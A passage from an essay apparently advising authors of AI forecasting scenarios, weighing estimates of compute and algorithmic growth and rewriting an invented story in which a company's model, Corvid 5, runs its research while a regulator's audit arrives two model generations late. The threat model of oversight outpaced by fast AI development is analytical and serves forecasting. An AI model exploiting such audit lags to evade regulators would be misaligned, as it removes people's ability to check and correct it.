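Other estimates of the trends give somewhat different dates. With the more recent figure of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute, the base case takes 3.9 years instead of 3.5. The Centre for Future Generations starts its plateau scenario at 2.5-fold growth, which gives 4.6 years even without the slowdown it expects. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal Anthropic estimate that improvements made after the main training run add another threefold gain each year. Counting those would cut the base case to 2.5 years, so an author has to say what "effective compute" includes.

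The rate of algorithmic progress matters most when hardware stalls. Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold a year would lengthen the base case to 4.7 years, and the case with no growth in physical compute from 8.4 years to almost 20.

### The weak point

The 8.4-year figure assumes that a shortage of chips for experiments wouldn't slow work on algorithms, which is far from certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that hardware and algorithms work together, so it isn't safe to extend one trend very far while holding the other constant.

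In their own projection for the next decade, they assume that algorithms become about 5.4 times as efficient for every tenfold increase in physical compute. The last column of the table applies that ratio throughout. If spending stops growing, physical compute rises only 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency only 1.24-fold. Together they give 1.68-fold growth a year, so a 10,000-fold gain takes almost 18 years. If physical compute stops growing, algorithms stop improving too.

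The ratio is an assumption made for the projection, not a measured law, and the truth probably lies between the two columns. If half of algorithmic progress (on a logarithmic scale) would continue on a fixed stock of chips, the case with no growth in physical compute would take about 17 years. This uncertainty is far larger than any difference between electronic and optical chips.

It also means that an author who lists "more chips" and "better algorithms" as two routes to the same level may have only one, because both may require physical compute.

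### The same passage written twice

Here is the audit story as an author might first write it, with an invented company and an invented chip:

> In March 2029 Halden switches on 400,000 Lumen-3 photonic processors in Nevada. Each does the work of a hundred ordinary chips, and by June they have trained Corvid 5, which takes over the company's research. Only the Lumen-3 can train a model this large in three months, so Halden's rivals drop out. Corvid 6 follows in September and Corvid 7 in December. That month the regulator publishes its six-month audit of Corvid 5, which Halden retired in the autumn.

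If photonic chips turn out to be a disappointment, readers will assume that the regulator has nothing to worry about. The rewritten version keeps the company, the dates and the chip, but the regulator's problem no longer depends on the chip:

> By June 2029 Halden has more than 10,000 times the effective compute it had at the start of 2027, and its new model, Corvid 5, takes over the company's research. Photonic processors have supplied part of the gain, and bigger budgets and better training methods the rest. Halden can train a new model in three months on machines it already owns. Its rivals are close behind, so it doesn't wait for the regulator. Corvid 6 follows in September and Corvid 7 in December. That month the regulator publishes its audit of Corvid 5. The inspectors have spent half a year on a system that Halden retired in the autumn.
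>
> *Author's note: The photonic processors are an illustration. Without them, current trends would bring Halden to the same point in the middle of 2030, or in 2033 or later if investment stops growing. The audit comes two generations late on any hardware that lets Halden train a new model every three months.*

The change removes one event, the exit of Halden's rivals. They dropped out only because they couldn't get the Lumen-3, so they have to come back if other chips will work. Their return helps here because it gives Halden a reason not to wait for the audit. In a story about one company taking over the world, it could invalidate the conclusion.

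The note makes it easier to say what would prove the author wrong. A delay to the Lumen-3 would refute only the first version of the scenario. The revised version fails if laboratories pass the 10,000-fold mark and AI still can't run their research, if new models take a year to train, or if regulators learn to audit a system in a few weeks. The author should also add a deadline, such as the end of 2035, because a scenario whose starting point never arrives could otherwise never be proved wrong.
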